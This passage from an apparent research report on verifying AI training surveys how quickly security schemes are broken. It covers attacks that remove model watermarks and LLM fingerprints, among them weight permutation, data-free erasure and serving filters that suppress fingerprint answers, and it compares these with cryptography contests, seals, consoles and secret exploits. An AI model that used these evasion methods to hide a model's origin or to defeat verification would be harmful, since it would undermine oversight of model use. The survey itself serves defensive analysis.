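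One of the eleven results may not count as a full break. DAWN protects a model offered only as an online service by giving false answers to a small share of queries, so that any copy will learn them. On CIFAR-10, the only attack that removed this watermark trained a new model from scratch. The thief avoided having to label data but probably saved little or no computation.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dehydration*, reduced the data requirement much further. Their attack, Dehydra, uses a stolen model's internals to reconstruct something like the secret inputs, then trains the model to forget them. It erased all ten black-box watermarks tested with less than 2 per cent of the training data, and five of them with no data at all. The models kept at least 90 per cent of their accuracy, which is a looser standard than Lukas's, since a model that was right 94 per cent of the time could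 fall to about 85 per cent and still meet it.

### Attacks on marks in weights

Designers of white-box marks had good reason to expect better results. Pruning (deleting less important weights) and fine-tuning (brief further training) could remove such marks only by changing the weights so much that accuracy collapsed. But in April 2022, *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues) showed that a thief can change the weights drastically without changing any of the model's answers.

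The attack relies on the fact that many different sets of weights describe the same network. Neurons in a layer can swap places if their connections move with them. A neuron that multiplies its input by 2 on the way in and by 3 on the way out can multiply by 4 and then 1.5 instead, with the same effect. Signs can also flip if neighbouring layers compensate. White-box watermarks depended on the order, size and sign of particular weights, all of which these changes alter. After a random series of such changes, the messages extracted from nine schemes published between 2017 and 2022 were almost random. The thief needed no data or training, and did not need to know that the model had a watermark.

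The same group's 2023 attack added neurons without changing the network's output. Some of the added neurons cancel each other out, while others come from splitting one working neuron into two that together do the same job. The verification procedures were designed for a suspect network with the same shape as the original, so on the altered network they read the message from the wrong place or could not run. Yan and colleagues concluded that nine published schemes needed amended verification procedures.

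A program written to find and delete the extra neurons recovered the original mark only when the verifier had a copy of the original marked model. A company suing over a stolen model would have that copy, but a treaty inspector might have only the secret key.

### Language-model fingerprints

Language model researchers usually call these marks fingerprints. The term also covers odd behaviour that a model already has, which a verifier can look for without altering the model. In 2024, a Stanford team withdrew its Llama3-V model after outsiders used a fingerprint to show that it derived from a Chinese model. But that case is little evidence of how well fingerprints work against a thief who is trying to evade them.

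In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten schemes in September 2025 against a thief who runs the stolen model as an online service and knows the published method but not the secret questions. The service can block suspicious questions or alter suspicious answers, so the thief does not have to erase anything from the weights.

Six of the schemes train the model to memorise fixed answers. The model is usually far more confident about these than about ordinary answers, so the service can detect and suppress them. For Instructional Fingerprinting, the attack defeated every check and reduced the model's scores on four standard tests by less than 5 per cent. Three other schemes use questions made of strange strings of characters, which a small language model could pick out with almost no effect on ordinary users. The tenth scheme, domain-specific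 watermarks, trains the model to favour words on a "green list" when it writes about a chosen subject. The attackers worked out part of the list and defeated 65 per cent of the checks.

The study's summary gives attack success rates of 94 to 100 per cent for the other nine schemes. Those rates count individual questions, but a verifier would decide from many questions together. They also vary with the model and with how strictly the verifier compares answers. EditMF, which teaches the model facts about invented novels, still passed about 30 per cent of its checks on a Llama model when the verifier asked each question in four different ways. A verifier could reasonably treat that as a match, so EditMF was fully broken only in some of the tests.

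### How long each scheme lasted

| Scheme and location of the mark | Published | Earliest removal in these studies | Lag | Data needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida (weights) | 2017 | 2021 | At most 4 years | Unlabelled images | Short further training |
| Logo, noise and unrelated images (responses) | 2018 | June 2019 | About 1 year | Unlabelled images | Less than retraining |
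| Adi (responses) | 2018 | June 2019 | About 1 year | Unlabelled images | Less than retraining |
| DeepSigns (neuron signals) | 2019 | 2021 | About 2 years | None | Negligible |
| Piracy-resistant watermarks (responses) | 2019 | September 2023 | At most 4 years | Under 2 per cent of training data | Some further training |
| Passport-Aware (weights) | 2020 | April 2022 | About 2 years | None | No training |
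| Entangled watermarks (responses) | 2021 | 2021 | Under 1 year | 500,000 unlabelled images for ImageNet | About 25 per cent of retraining |
| RIGA, Greedy Residuals, Lottery Verification (weights) | 2021 | April 2022 | 4 to 16 months | None | No training |
| Instructional Fingerprinting (responses) | January 2024 | September 2025 | 20 months | None | Extra work per answer |
| Chain&Hash (responses) | July 2024 | September 2025 | 14 months | None | Extra work per answer |
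| MergePrint (responses) | October 2024 | September 2025 | 11 months | Ordinary user questions | A small filtering model |
| Perinucleus (responses) | February 2025 | September 2025 | 7 months | None | Extra work per answer |
| Implicit Fingerprint (responses) | March 2025 | September 2025 | 6 months | None | Extra work per answer |
| RoFL (responses) | May 2025 | September 2025 | 4 months | Ordinary user questions | A small filtering model |
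| FPEdit and EditMF (responses) | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 to 2 months | None | Extra work per answer |
| Domain-specific watermarks (responses) | May 2025 | Partial break, September 2025 | At least 17 months | None, but a comparison model | Statistical analysis |

The lags are approximate. Most of the image schemes are dated by their conference papers, but some designs had appeared as preprints a year or more earlier, which would lengthen their lags. Earlier attacks would shorten other lags, such as the one that Yan and colleagues credit with overwriting Uchida's mark. Dehydra is dated by its September 2023 preprint, which appeared more than a year before the conference paper.

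As with Intel's processor families, many rows share an end date. One study tested all the language-model fingerprints, so the newest schemes have short lags mostly because they were published shortly before it. The four largest studies of image models list 41 schemes in total, but fewer than 25 distinct ones. Most of the ten schemes in Dehydra had already failed in 2021, so its main contribution was to show that removal needed very little data.

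### Why the designers' own tests missed these attacks

Almost all the designers had tested their schemes against attacks and reported that the marks survived, but they had left out many of the known attacks. Lee and colleagues checked which of the six known attacks the designers had tried on each of the 11 schemes they studied, and found that the designers had run 28 of the 66 possible tests. They had tested eight schemes against fine-tuning and eight against pruning, but only one against model stealing, in which the thief trains a copy on the marked model's answers. All six attacks were already available when the designers published their schemes.

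Ordinary users fine-tune models to adapt them and prune them to make them smaller. Testing a watermark against these changes shows whether it survives normal use, but is a poor test of whether it survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. Watermark designers had also mostly assumed that a thief would not know how the watermark worked. Researchers who dropped this assumption could target the particular feature that carried the message. Designers of defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, had made the same mistake.

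When designers tested white-box watermarks, every attack they tried harmed the model before it removed the mark. This wrongly suggested that the mark could not be removed without harming the model. No one had yet tried swapping and rescaling neurons, which removes the mark but leaves the model's abilities intact.

Some fingerprints have failed even ordinary tests when outside researchers ran them. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two rounds of fine-tuning on public datasets erased Chain&Hash entirely and left Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues found that further training on French conversations removed Instructional Fingerprinting from two of three models. Both papers propose rival schemes, so the researchers had an interest in these results, but both found that Instructional Fingerprinting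 can fail after further training.

### Repairs that raised the attacker's cost

Entangled watermarks, designed by members of the team behind proof-of-learning, were a direct response to model stealing. They make the network process secret inputs and ordinary ones in similar ways, so that a copy is more likely to learn the mark. In Lukas's tests on ImageNet, entangled watermarks withstood every attack that modified the stolen model and were among the slowest to remove. But transfer learning still removed them with about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining, and with a loss of three percentage points of accuracy that many thieves would accept.

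Verifiers of language models can make evasion harder by loosening their checks. When Instructional Fingerprinting's verifier required the answer to begin with an exact phrase, the simplest attack evaded nearly every check. Accepting a keyword anywhere in the answer cut that attack's evasion rate to 38 per cent. Nasery and colleagues then built a stronger attack, which compares several possible answers to guess the keyword and raised the rate to 87.5 per cent. Training the model to be less confident about its memorised answers would make those answers harder to detect, but easier to erase by fine-tuning.

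For marks in weights, the obvious fix is to measure something that swapping and rescaling neurons cannot change. Several designs do this by looking for natural similarities between related models instead of embedding a message. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity across the network, and in its designers' tests it still recognised related models after both kinds of change. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested several ways of comparing weights. A simple one separated related models from unrelated ones perfectly on unaltered copies, but its scores fell by 97 per cent after changes that left the model's answers intact. The paper's own measure combines weights so that those changes cancel out.

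*SELF* (2025) tested its scheme against an attacker who knows exactly which weights the verifier will examine and trains the model to disguise them, which is a tougher test than most earlier designs had faced. The tests of all three schemes were better than those run from 2017 to 2021, but they were still run by the schemes' own designers. None of the three has a published record of surviving an outside team's attack.

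### Schemes still standing in 2026

The evidence of surviving independent attack is strongest for domain-specific watermarks. Nasery and colleagues counted an answer as passing if an unmarked model would give such a result less than 1 per cent of the time. After their attack, 35 per cent of answers still passed. A verifier could easily identify the model from 100 answers, because about 35 would pass, compared with an average of less than one for an unmarked model. The attack also reduced the model's usefulness by 8 per cent. By the criterion used here, the break is only partial, although a thief who discovered the marked subject could make the model refuse questions about it.

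This resilience reduces the model's quality more than the designers had estimated. They used French as the marked subject and reported little loss. Hwang and colleagues repeated the work on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and found that accuracy on French tests, such as multiple-choice questions, fell only from 64 to 61 per cent. But when the model wrote stories in French, the average rating another language model gave them fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text looks to a language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. The original paper had used that name for a different quantity.

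Halving the mark's strength left it detectable but still more than doubled perplexity, and halving it again made it too weak to detect reliably. Hwang's team proposes marking only words that the model was already almost as likely to choose as the most likely word. Each answer then provides less evidence, but a verifier can combine the evidence from many answers.

Other recent schemes depend heavily on secrecy. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) found that an attacker who had the secret questions could evade detection completely, while one who knew only the general method almost always failed. Secrecy may protect only the first check, however, because the suspect's service receives the questions and could record them.

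Many designers have not changed their tests since the 2025 attacks. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tests robustness to fine-tuning and quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers an attacker who tries to filter out suspicious questions, but assumes the attacker does not know the fingerprint's form. Although Hwang's team includes two of the researchers behind the 2025 attacks, it also tested its improved mark against ordinary transformations, such as compression and further training, and not against an attacker trying to learn the green list.

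## Are these three records typical of new security schemes?

The failure rate of new security schemes varies widely by field. Researchers broke about half of the entrants in a large cryptography contest within six years, while one laboratory team defeated every tamper-indicating seal it tested. Proof-of-learning and model watermarks did worse than the contest's entrants and about as badly as other statistical defences in machine learning. Trusted execution environments did better than seals. But the original Xbox One games console withstood attacks by its owners for twelve years, about four times as long as SGX lasted before the Foreshadow attack.

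The fairest comparisons start from a list of schemes drawn up before anyone knew which would fail, because such a list also includes the schemes that have not been broken.

### Sixty-nine new ciphers

In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 entries to a contest for encryption and digital signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts how many had failed by 1 November 2023.

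NIST wanted every entrant to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a widely used cipher with a 128-bit key. It estimated that finding an AES-128 key by trial and error takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Bernstein counted an entrant as broken if a published attack could defeat its claimed security property in fewer operations than that. He considered only the smallest version of each design, ignored software faults and gave entrants the benefit of any doubt, so he warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

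This criterion is close to the one for a full break, since both compare the work an attack requires with the amount the designers promised. But a scheme can fail Bernstein's test and still be safe in practice. The attack on an entrant called LEDAkem needs about 2⁹⁷ operations, which nobody could carry out today. The last column of the table therefore counts only attacks that Bernstein marks as demonstrated.

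| Group of entrants | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Broken by a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round entrants | 69 | 33 (48%) | 20 (29%) |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) | 6 (13%) |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) | 4 (14%) |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

Most of the failures came early. Researchers broke 21 of the 69 entrants, or 30 per cent, in NIST's first round, which lasted roughly a year. Bernstein estimates that about a third of the 15 entrants in the late-1990s contest that produced AES were also broken within 12 months. Of the 48 entrants that survived NIST's first round, a quarter failed later, at an average of about 6 per cent a year.

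The schemes were designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, but almost half of them were broken, all with ordinary computers.

### Could experts pick the safer schemes?

In January 2019 NIST chose 28 of the 48 unbroken entrants for the second round. It had said that security was its most important criterion, but it kept ten of the twelve entrants that later failed and only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1% of the time.

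That calculation treats each failure as independent, and Bernstein acknowledges that they were not. Four of the ten used the same type of mathematics and were broken by a single paper. Another two were closely related designs broken by one attack, so the ten failures came from six discoveries. Counting only demonstrated attacks also removes most of the difference between the groups, leaving failure rates of 14 per cent for the chosen entrants and 10 per cent for the others.

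Bernstein suggests two explanations for the remaining difference. NIST may have favored speed over security, and faster schemes may be weaker. Or researchers may have focused on certain schemes because NIST chose them, in which case the others would look safer only because fewer people attacked them. Bernstein is a persistent critic of NIST, but he published his data and scripts for others to check.

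The evidence suggests that NIST's experts could not tell which unbroken schemes would last, though it does not show that they did worse than chance. A treaty body that appoints a panel to choose between untested mechanisms should not expect the panel's choices to last much longer than the alternatives.

Bernstein wrote about the contest again in June 2026 but did not update the count. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) concerns schemes that rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These schemes include 12 of the 28 chosen entrants, among them Kyber, which NIST has since standardised as ML-KEM. Two papers from late 2025 claim to slightly reduce the computation needed to attack lattice schemes, and one from February 2026 claims a small reduction against ML-KEM's particular structure, but none of these results is a break.

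Kyber's software has been less secure than its mathematics. Its developers have issued three rounds of emergency patches because an attacker could learn secrets by timing the reference program. The 2023 count excludes such faults, but a verifier would be exposed to them because it would run the software.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme, and SIKE, an encryption scheme, survived the first round and NIST's selection, then were completely broken in 2022. Bernstein reports that the attack on Rainbow computed the secret key from the public key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Breaking one version of SIKE took about ten minutes on a single processor core. Two teams independently found fast attacks on SIKE, and later work recovered a secret from a larger version in 11 seconds.

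NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round only a few weeks before it was broken. In the first round, one reviewer had given reasons to think that attacks on SIKE would be harder than its designers claimed. A verifier who planned to replace SIKE at the first sign of weakness might have had no warning. By contrast, researchers had published partial breaks of SGX before Foreshadow.

Both schemes went unbroken for more than four years while specialists around the world had the full designs and a good reason to attack them. Few proposed verification mechanisms will receive that much scrutiny before a state relies on them.

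### Defences against adversarial examples

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop attackers from fooling models with slightly altered inputs. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) says he has broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. He chose his targets and gives no figure for defences that withstood his attacks, so this total does not give a failure rate.

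He broke the defence in his 2024 example before its designers had presented it at the conference, one of the most prestigious in computer security. He changed one line of the designers' test code, and the protected model's accuracy dropped to zero. The designers added a component, which he also defeated by changing one line. They then made much larger changes to the code, and in late May he broke the defence a third time.

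The reviewers could have caught the problem with simple arithmetic. The paper claimed that the model could still recognise more than 60 per cent of handwritten digits after an attacker had changed every pixel by up to half the range from black to white. Changes that large can turn every image the same shade of grey. Any model would then have to guess among ten digits, and could be right no more than 10 per cent of the time.

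Carlini agrees that most security defences eventually fail, but says that breaking one usually takes an interesting new attack. Here, correcting the designers' own test was enough. As with many watermarks, the claim of security meant only that the designers' own attacks had failed.

### Tamper-indicating seals

Seals are the closest physical comparison in arms control. A seal should show an inspector whether someone has opened a container, but it does not have to keep anyone out. Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a fake, without the inspector noticing.

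A team at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested hundreds of seals over many years. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 designs, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. The team fooled all 79 with quick, simple methods. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, extended the work to another 198 seals. A later summary from the laboratory says the team could defeat every seal it had studied, using tools and methods available to almost anyone.

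*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) gives the most detailed figures. They cover 244 designs, 19 per cent of which played a part in nuclear safeguards.

| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |

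Expensive and sophisticated seals were hardly any better. Across 393 attacks, the time needed to defeat a seal was at most weakly correlated with its price or level of technology.

The 12 minutes are working time, whereas the survival times for SGX and proof-of-learning are calendar time. A seal that takes 12 minutes to defeat could be on sale for years before anyone tried, and its calendar record would look excellent.

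Johnston and Warner think that seals can work much better than this. Most of the attacks have cheap countermeasures, provided that inspectors know each seal's weaknesses, look for likely attacks and practise on real examples. But expertise alone may not be enough. In 2006, a student on the team used simple methods to tamper with packaged consumer products, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than guessing at identifying which ones. Nuclear inspectors trained on a particular seal might do better, but this would need to be tested.

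### The Xbox One

Console makers, like treaty verifiers, have to protect hardware from its owner. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about the Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. The Xbox One had been on sale for almost six years without being modified this way. Microsoft designed it with physical attacks in mind and worked with AMD on a special chip that did not trust anything it read from storage or even from memory.

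In 2024, researchers released Collateral Damage, a partial break that exploited a flaw in the console's operating system. Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* explains that it gave owners full control of the virtual machine where apps run but did not let them play pirated games. Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack used, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

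The full break came in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. By interfering with the power supply as the console started, he took control of the boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first and checks everything after it. Microsoft's design relied on this code always running as written. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says that Gaasedelen needed physical access, custom equipment and from about 100,000 to millions of restarts to find the right timing. Microsoft cannot repair affected consoles because the boot ROM is part of the chip. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original model.

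The Xbox One probably lasted twelve years because of both strong design and modest demand for a hack. Microsoft offers a Developer Mode in which owners can run their own apps, and Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* says that parts of the community saw hacking as unnecessary. But TweakTown describes numerous failed attempts over more than a decade. A state trying to hide a training run would have a much stronger motive than a console owner.

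The software on Sony's PlayStation 5 has been broken much faster. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, reports an attack released around the end of September 2026 that works on every version of the system software up to one from July, so the July version lasted about three months at most. On 20 October, Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, described a video that appears to show an attack on the newest version. Hawking wonders whether AI coding tools have sped up these attacks, but he has no evidence from the hackers.

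### What long-lasting schemes have in common

AES has survived more testing than the Xbox One. The US government adopted it in 2001, and sixteen years later NIST was still using it as the standard that new schemes had to match. Four features could help explain why some schemes last, although each has exceptions.

A scheme with a narrow function needs less code, which gives attackers fewer places to look. AES only encrypts and decrypts data with a key. The Xbox One's boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, small enough for Microsoft to review heavily. Intel, by contrast, keeps adding code to TDX's firmware. But a narrow function doesn't guarantee that a scheme will last, since seals do a simpler job than any of these and the median seal was defeated in 43 seconds.

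A precise security claim also helps researchers expose a weak scheme before anyone depends on it, because everyone can agree on what counts as a break. NIST set its entrants a numerical target, and researchers quickly showed that 21 had missed it. Proof-of-learning had no such agreed target, which left room for the dispute over its first attack.

NIST's contest was valuable largely because it exposed schemes to public attack before they were adopted. All 21 first-round failures happened before NIST had standardized any of the schemes. TEE makers have usually sold their products first and learned of the flaws later. Public attack before release is not essential, since Microsoft also sold the Xbox One without an open contest, but few manufacturers could count on repeating its result.

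Replaceable parts limit the damage from a break, though they do not prevent one. In 2010, researchers proposed a lattice size that they thought would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Better attacks gradually reduced that figure, and later designers switched to much larger lattices in response. The cr.yp.to blog recommends encrypting with both ML-KEM and an older elliptic-curve scheme, so that an attacker has to break both. Neither remedy is available to the owner of an original Xbox One, or to a verifier relying on servers whose memory encryption Intel cannot update.

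Rainbow and SIKE were broken even though both had narrow functions and precise claims and had gone through years of public attack. Bernstein complains that cryptographers often propose signs of a secure design without testing whether those signs predict anything. The same criticism applies to these four features, since they come from a few schemes known to have lasted. They are reasonable requirements for a new mechanism, but a verifier should not expect one to last longer because it meets them.

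### Which comparison fits each kind of mechanism

Consoles are the best comparison for chips in a building that the prover controls, because in both cases the attacker owns the machine, can open it and may need to succeed only once to learn how to deceive the verifier. The Xbox One's twelve years is an optimistic figure that applies only to chips designed from the start with a hostile owner in mind. Today's server TEEs were not designed this way, so their own shorter record is a better guide. The Los Alamos results are a better comparison for the locks, cabinets and enclosures around the chips. Anything that an inspector has to judge by eye should count as easy to defeat until a hostile team has tested both the device and the inspectors.

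Statistical checks on training, such as proof-of-learning and most watermarks, are in the same group as defences against adversarial examples, and their short survival times are normal for that group. These checks rely on thresholds, and nobody has proved that only honest provers can meet them, so an attacker can keep adjusting the evidence until it passes.

Of the three records, the NIST contest is the closest match for cryptographic proofs, such as the zero-knowledge proofs of training that several teams are developing, because their designers can make exact claims about what a cheat would have to compute. For a proof system that relies on new mathematics, a reasonable starting estimate is a risk of about 30 per cent that it will be broken in its first year of serious public attack, with a lower risk in each later year. A system built on older, well-studied problems should be less likely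 to be broken. In either case, the verifier has to add the risk of software faults like Kyber's.

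## Does the published record give the true rate of breaking?

The published record gives only a rough estimate of the true rate of breaking. Researchers write up the attacks that work and drop most of those that fail, so the record exaggerates how often schemes break under attack. Breaks also enter the record too late, because whoever finds a flaw first may keep it secret for years. Most proposed schemes have never faced a serious attack, so the lack of a published break is very weak evidence that they are secure. Of these problems, secrecy matters most to a verifier whose opponent is a state.

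### Reasons the record may be too harsh

Failed attempts to break a scheme are hard to publish, so broken schemes are overrepresented in the published record. Carlini's tally of broken defences, for example, leaves out those that resisted him. This bias is smaller when researchers test a group of schemes and report every result. The finding that domain-specific watermarks partly survived an attack was published because the same study also tested nine fingerprints that did worse.

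SGX and proof-of-learning are single schemes, so unpublished failures can't change when each first broke. But analysts can bias the failure rate by how they choose schemes. SGX is an obvious precedent because its failures are famous, and any collection of famous failures will have a failure rate near 100 per cent. In the NIST contest, where the entrants were listed before anyone knew which would break, the rate was 48 per cent after six years.

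Laboratory attacks may also be hard to use for real cheating. A state hiding a training run might have to deceive the verifier on thousands of machines for months. Interposers like DDRop's, at $159 each, would cost about $1.6 million for 10,000 servers, which a state could easily afford. But technicians would have to open every case, and any of them could reveal the cheating. Stealing an attestation key takes far fewer people, since one key can sign reports for many machines unless the verifier keeps a list of approved processors.

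In ordinary software, turning a laboratory result into a dependable attack is more likely to take weeks than years. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. The median time from finding a usable flaw to finishing the exploit was 22 days. Only 10 per cent took more than 90 days, though the slowest took 955, and 14 per cent of the entries never got past a rough demonstration. The developers had already judged these flaws worth the effort, so the figures leave out the least promising ones.

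### Flaws that stay secret for years

Researchers who intend to publish often wait while the vendor prepares a fix. ÆPIC Leak and Fabricked each stayed private for about eight months. People who never intend to publish can keep a flaw secret for much longer. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to records showing how long.

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, got its data from a private group that finds flaws in software and builds exploits for them. RAND calls the group Busby to hide its identity. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Three analysts spent a week going through the group's code and documents from 2002 to 2016, noting when the group had found each flaw and when, if ever, an outsider had made it public. The group held back another 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations.

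The survival analysis covered 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear status. Many were still secret when the study ended in March 2016, so Ablon and Bogart used statistical methods for censored observations.

| Measure | Time from private discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| A quarter had become public | 1.51 years |
| Half had become public (median) | 5.07 years |
| Three-quarters had become public | 9.53 years |
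| Average | 6.9 years |

The median could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7 to 7.6 years. The average is less certain because it depends on an assumption about how long the flaws that were still secret would last.

The study's other well-known figure is that outsiders had disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the stockpile after a year, which seems to imply much longer lives than the table does. If flaws became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13 per cent of them would be disclosed each year. The 5.7 per cent is lower partly because it is the median of the yearly results and partly because each year's stockpile included flaws that the group had only just found. That figure is useful to a government deciding how often to check its stockpile, but the table is a better guide to how long a single flaw lasts.

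These figures don't justify subtracting five years from every published survival time, because they describe flaws that a private group found first, and many published breaks may not have been found secretly beforehand. They also describe single flaws, mostly in ordinary software, whereas a verification scheme can have several. If a state held three flaws, each with an even chance of staying secret for five years, the chance that at least one would still be secret after five years is 87.5 per cent. This assumes that the disclosures are independent, which is doubtful because one disclosure often leads researchers to look for similar flaws nearby.

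Hardware flaws might stay secret longer than Busby's did. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because vendors rewrote the software, often without noticing the flaw. Independent rediscovery was a less common cause. Intel and AMD can rewrite firmware, but they can't accidentally remove a flaw from the circuits of a chip that is already in a data centre.

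Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says the study's dataset is small and may be unusual. It also objects that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy want to know how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw. The second objection matters less for a treaty, because a verifier wants to know how long a prover could use a flaw before the verifier learned of it, and publication is one of the main ways it would learn. The shortage of data is harder to overcome. When RAND researchers later modelled cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps, they had trouble with both the number and the quality of sources on how long exploits last.

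People who find flaws have several reasons not to disclose them. Some once worked for organisations that attack computers and see the value of an unknown flaw. Others belong to circles that consider disclosure bad form, save their discoveries for contests with large prizes, or find the vendor too difficult to deal with. States have the strongest reason, since publishing a flaw lets the vendor fix it. The Stuxnet worm, for example, used four undisclosed flaws in Microsoft software against Iran's nuclear programme.

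An example closer to verification comes from cryptography. Clark, Blaze and Smith recount in *Blood in the Water* that the US National Security Agency found a weakness in SHA-0, an early standard method for making digital fingerprints of files, at least two years before researchers outside the agency did. Anyone using the public record in those years would have counted SHA-0 as unbroken.

A published break gives only the latest possible date for the first discovery. Foreshadow shows that attackers could extract an SGX attestation key by 2018, but an intelligence service might have extracted one in 2016.

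### The quiet period after release

New software often goes unbroken for a while even when it contains many flaws. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) call this the honeymoon effect in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*. They examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs, using public reports of flaws from January 1999 to January 2008. They counted a flaw only if somebody had demonstrated a practical attack that used it.

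For each release, they compared the wait for the first flaw with the further wait for the second. The first wait was longer in 62 per cent of releases. If people found flaws at a constant rate, it would be longer about half the time. If flaws turned up the way ordinary bugs do, fastest just after release when the easy ones are still there, it would usually be shorter. The median wait for a first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases.

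The honeymoon effect is smaller than it first appears. Many of the 700 releases were successive versions of the same program, and 77 per cent of first flaws also affected an earlier version, so one discovery could end the honeymoon for several releases. About a fifth of the first flaws were public before the release containing them came out. Counting those cuts the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical release had no honeymoon.

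Clark and colleagues argue that the time before a program's first flaw is found depends more on attackers' familiarity with the program than on the quality of its code. Their best example is that researchers found 66 flaws in Windows Vista in its first year, but only 28 in Windows XP in its first year. Microsoft had said that stricter development methods made Vista safer, because researchers found 119 flaws in XP during Vista's first year, when XP was six years old. Access to the source code made surprisingly little difference. The median time to the first flaw was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed-source ones.

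The 77 per cent figure is weaker support for their argument. An earlier study traced 62 per cent of the flaws in the OpenBSD operating system to old code, which probably still made up most of the system. If most code is old, most first flaws will be in old code, no matter how familiar attackers are with it.

Clark, Blaze and Smith describe a similar pattern in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which lets two computers prove their identities to each other. After a long quiet period, a researcher published an attack in 1995. Four more followed in 1996 and four in 1997. The three researchers chose a handful of examples to make their case, so their paper can't establish how common the pattern is.

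For a verifier, a first year without published breaks is weak evidence that a mechanism is sound, and a first partial break is a reason to expect others soon. A mechanism that adds features to an existing processor may be broken within its first year, as happened with Intel's Whiskey Lake chips.

### Skilled effort matters more than time

The honeymoon effect, the unattacked proposals and the 12 minutes it took to devise an attack on the median seal all point to the same hidden variable, which is attention. Survival times count years on the calendar, but schemes break because skilled people work on them. As a rough approximation:

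time to first break ≈ skilled work needed ÷ skilled work done per year

Suppose breaking a new scheme takes six person-years of specialist work. A single academic working on it half-time would need 12 years. A state agency with 24 specialists would need three months if they could divide the work perfectly. In practice they couldn't, and luck matters too, but the same scheme could plausibly last a decade against the academic and less than a year against the agency.

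Unattacked schemes therefore make the published record look too good. Suppose designers publish 100 schemes, outsiders attack 20 of them, and 16 break. The record shows a failure rate of 16 per cent, but 80 per cent of the attacked schemes broke. For a new scheme that a state is certain to attack, 16 per cent is too low because it counts 80 schemes that nobody tested, and 80 per cent may be too high because researchers tend to pick targets that look weak. Many of the watermarks and training checks proposed since 2023 would be among the untested schemes.

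SGX, by contrast, gave researchers a reason to study attacks by someone who already controls the operating system. Before SGX, they had little reason to, since such an attacker could read everything anyway. SGX was supposed to keep secrets from this attacker, and Schwarz and Gruss explain that this made the research publishable. The research was also easier, because an attacker with full control can silence other programs, repeat the victim's calculation as often as necessary and adjust parts of the processor that an ordinary program can't reach. By 2020, Schwarz and Gruss could list 19 papers on such attacks, and they called the list a selection.

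Research on SGX then led to attacks on other targets. To spy on enclaves, researchers had to work out how processors guess which instructions will come next, and that knowledge later contributed to Spectre, an attack on ordinary programs that don't use SGX. Closer study of the fault behind Foreshadow showed that someone renting one virtual machine could use it to read data from others on the same computer. Cloud companies had to switch off hyper-threading or stop letting different customers share a processor core. Schwarz and Gruss doubt that anyone would have found this problem without the original attack on SGX. They helped discover several of the attacks they describe, so they have some interest in stressing the importance of this research, but they give specific examples of methods that were later used beyond SGX.

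Researchers also converge on a target once someone has found a way in. One person told Ablon and Bogart that it was like children playing football, all running after the ball. Experienced exploit developers can find a flaw with only a hint that a particular piece of code contains one.

SGX went three years before its first full break, under far more scrutiny than most new schemes get. A new TEE would also face attackers with tools and training that did not exist in 2015.

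Attention from attackers doesn't fully explain which schemes get broken, since about half of the NIST entrants survived public attack. Good design clearly helps, but we can see the benefit only among schemes that people have tried hard to break.

### Have AI systems changed the rate?

Nearly all the survival times in the record come from years when human specialists did most of the work of breaking schemes. If schemes break because of skilled effort, AI systems that can supply that effort cheaply should cause new schemes to break sooner.

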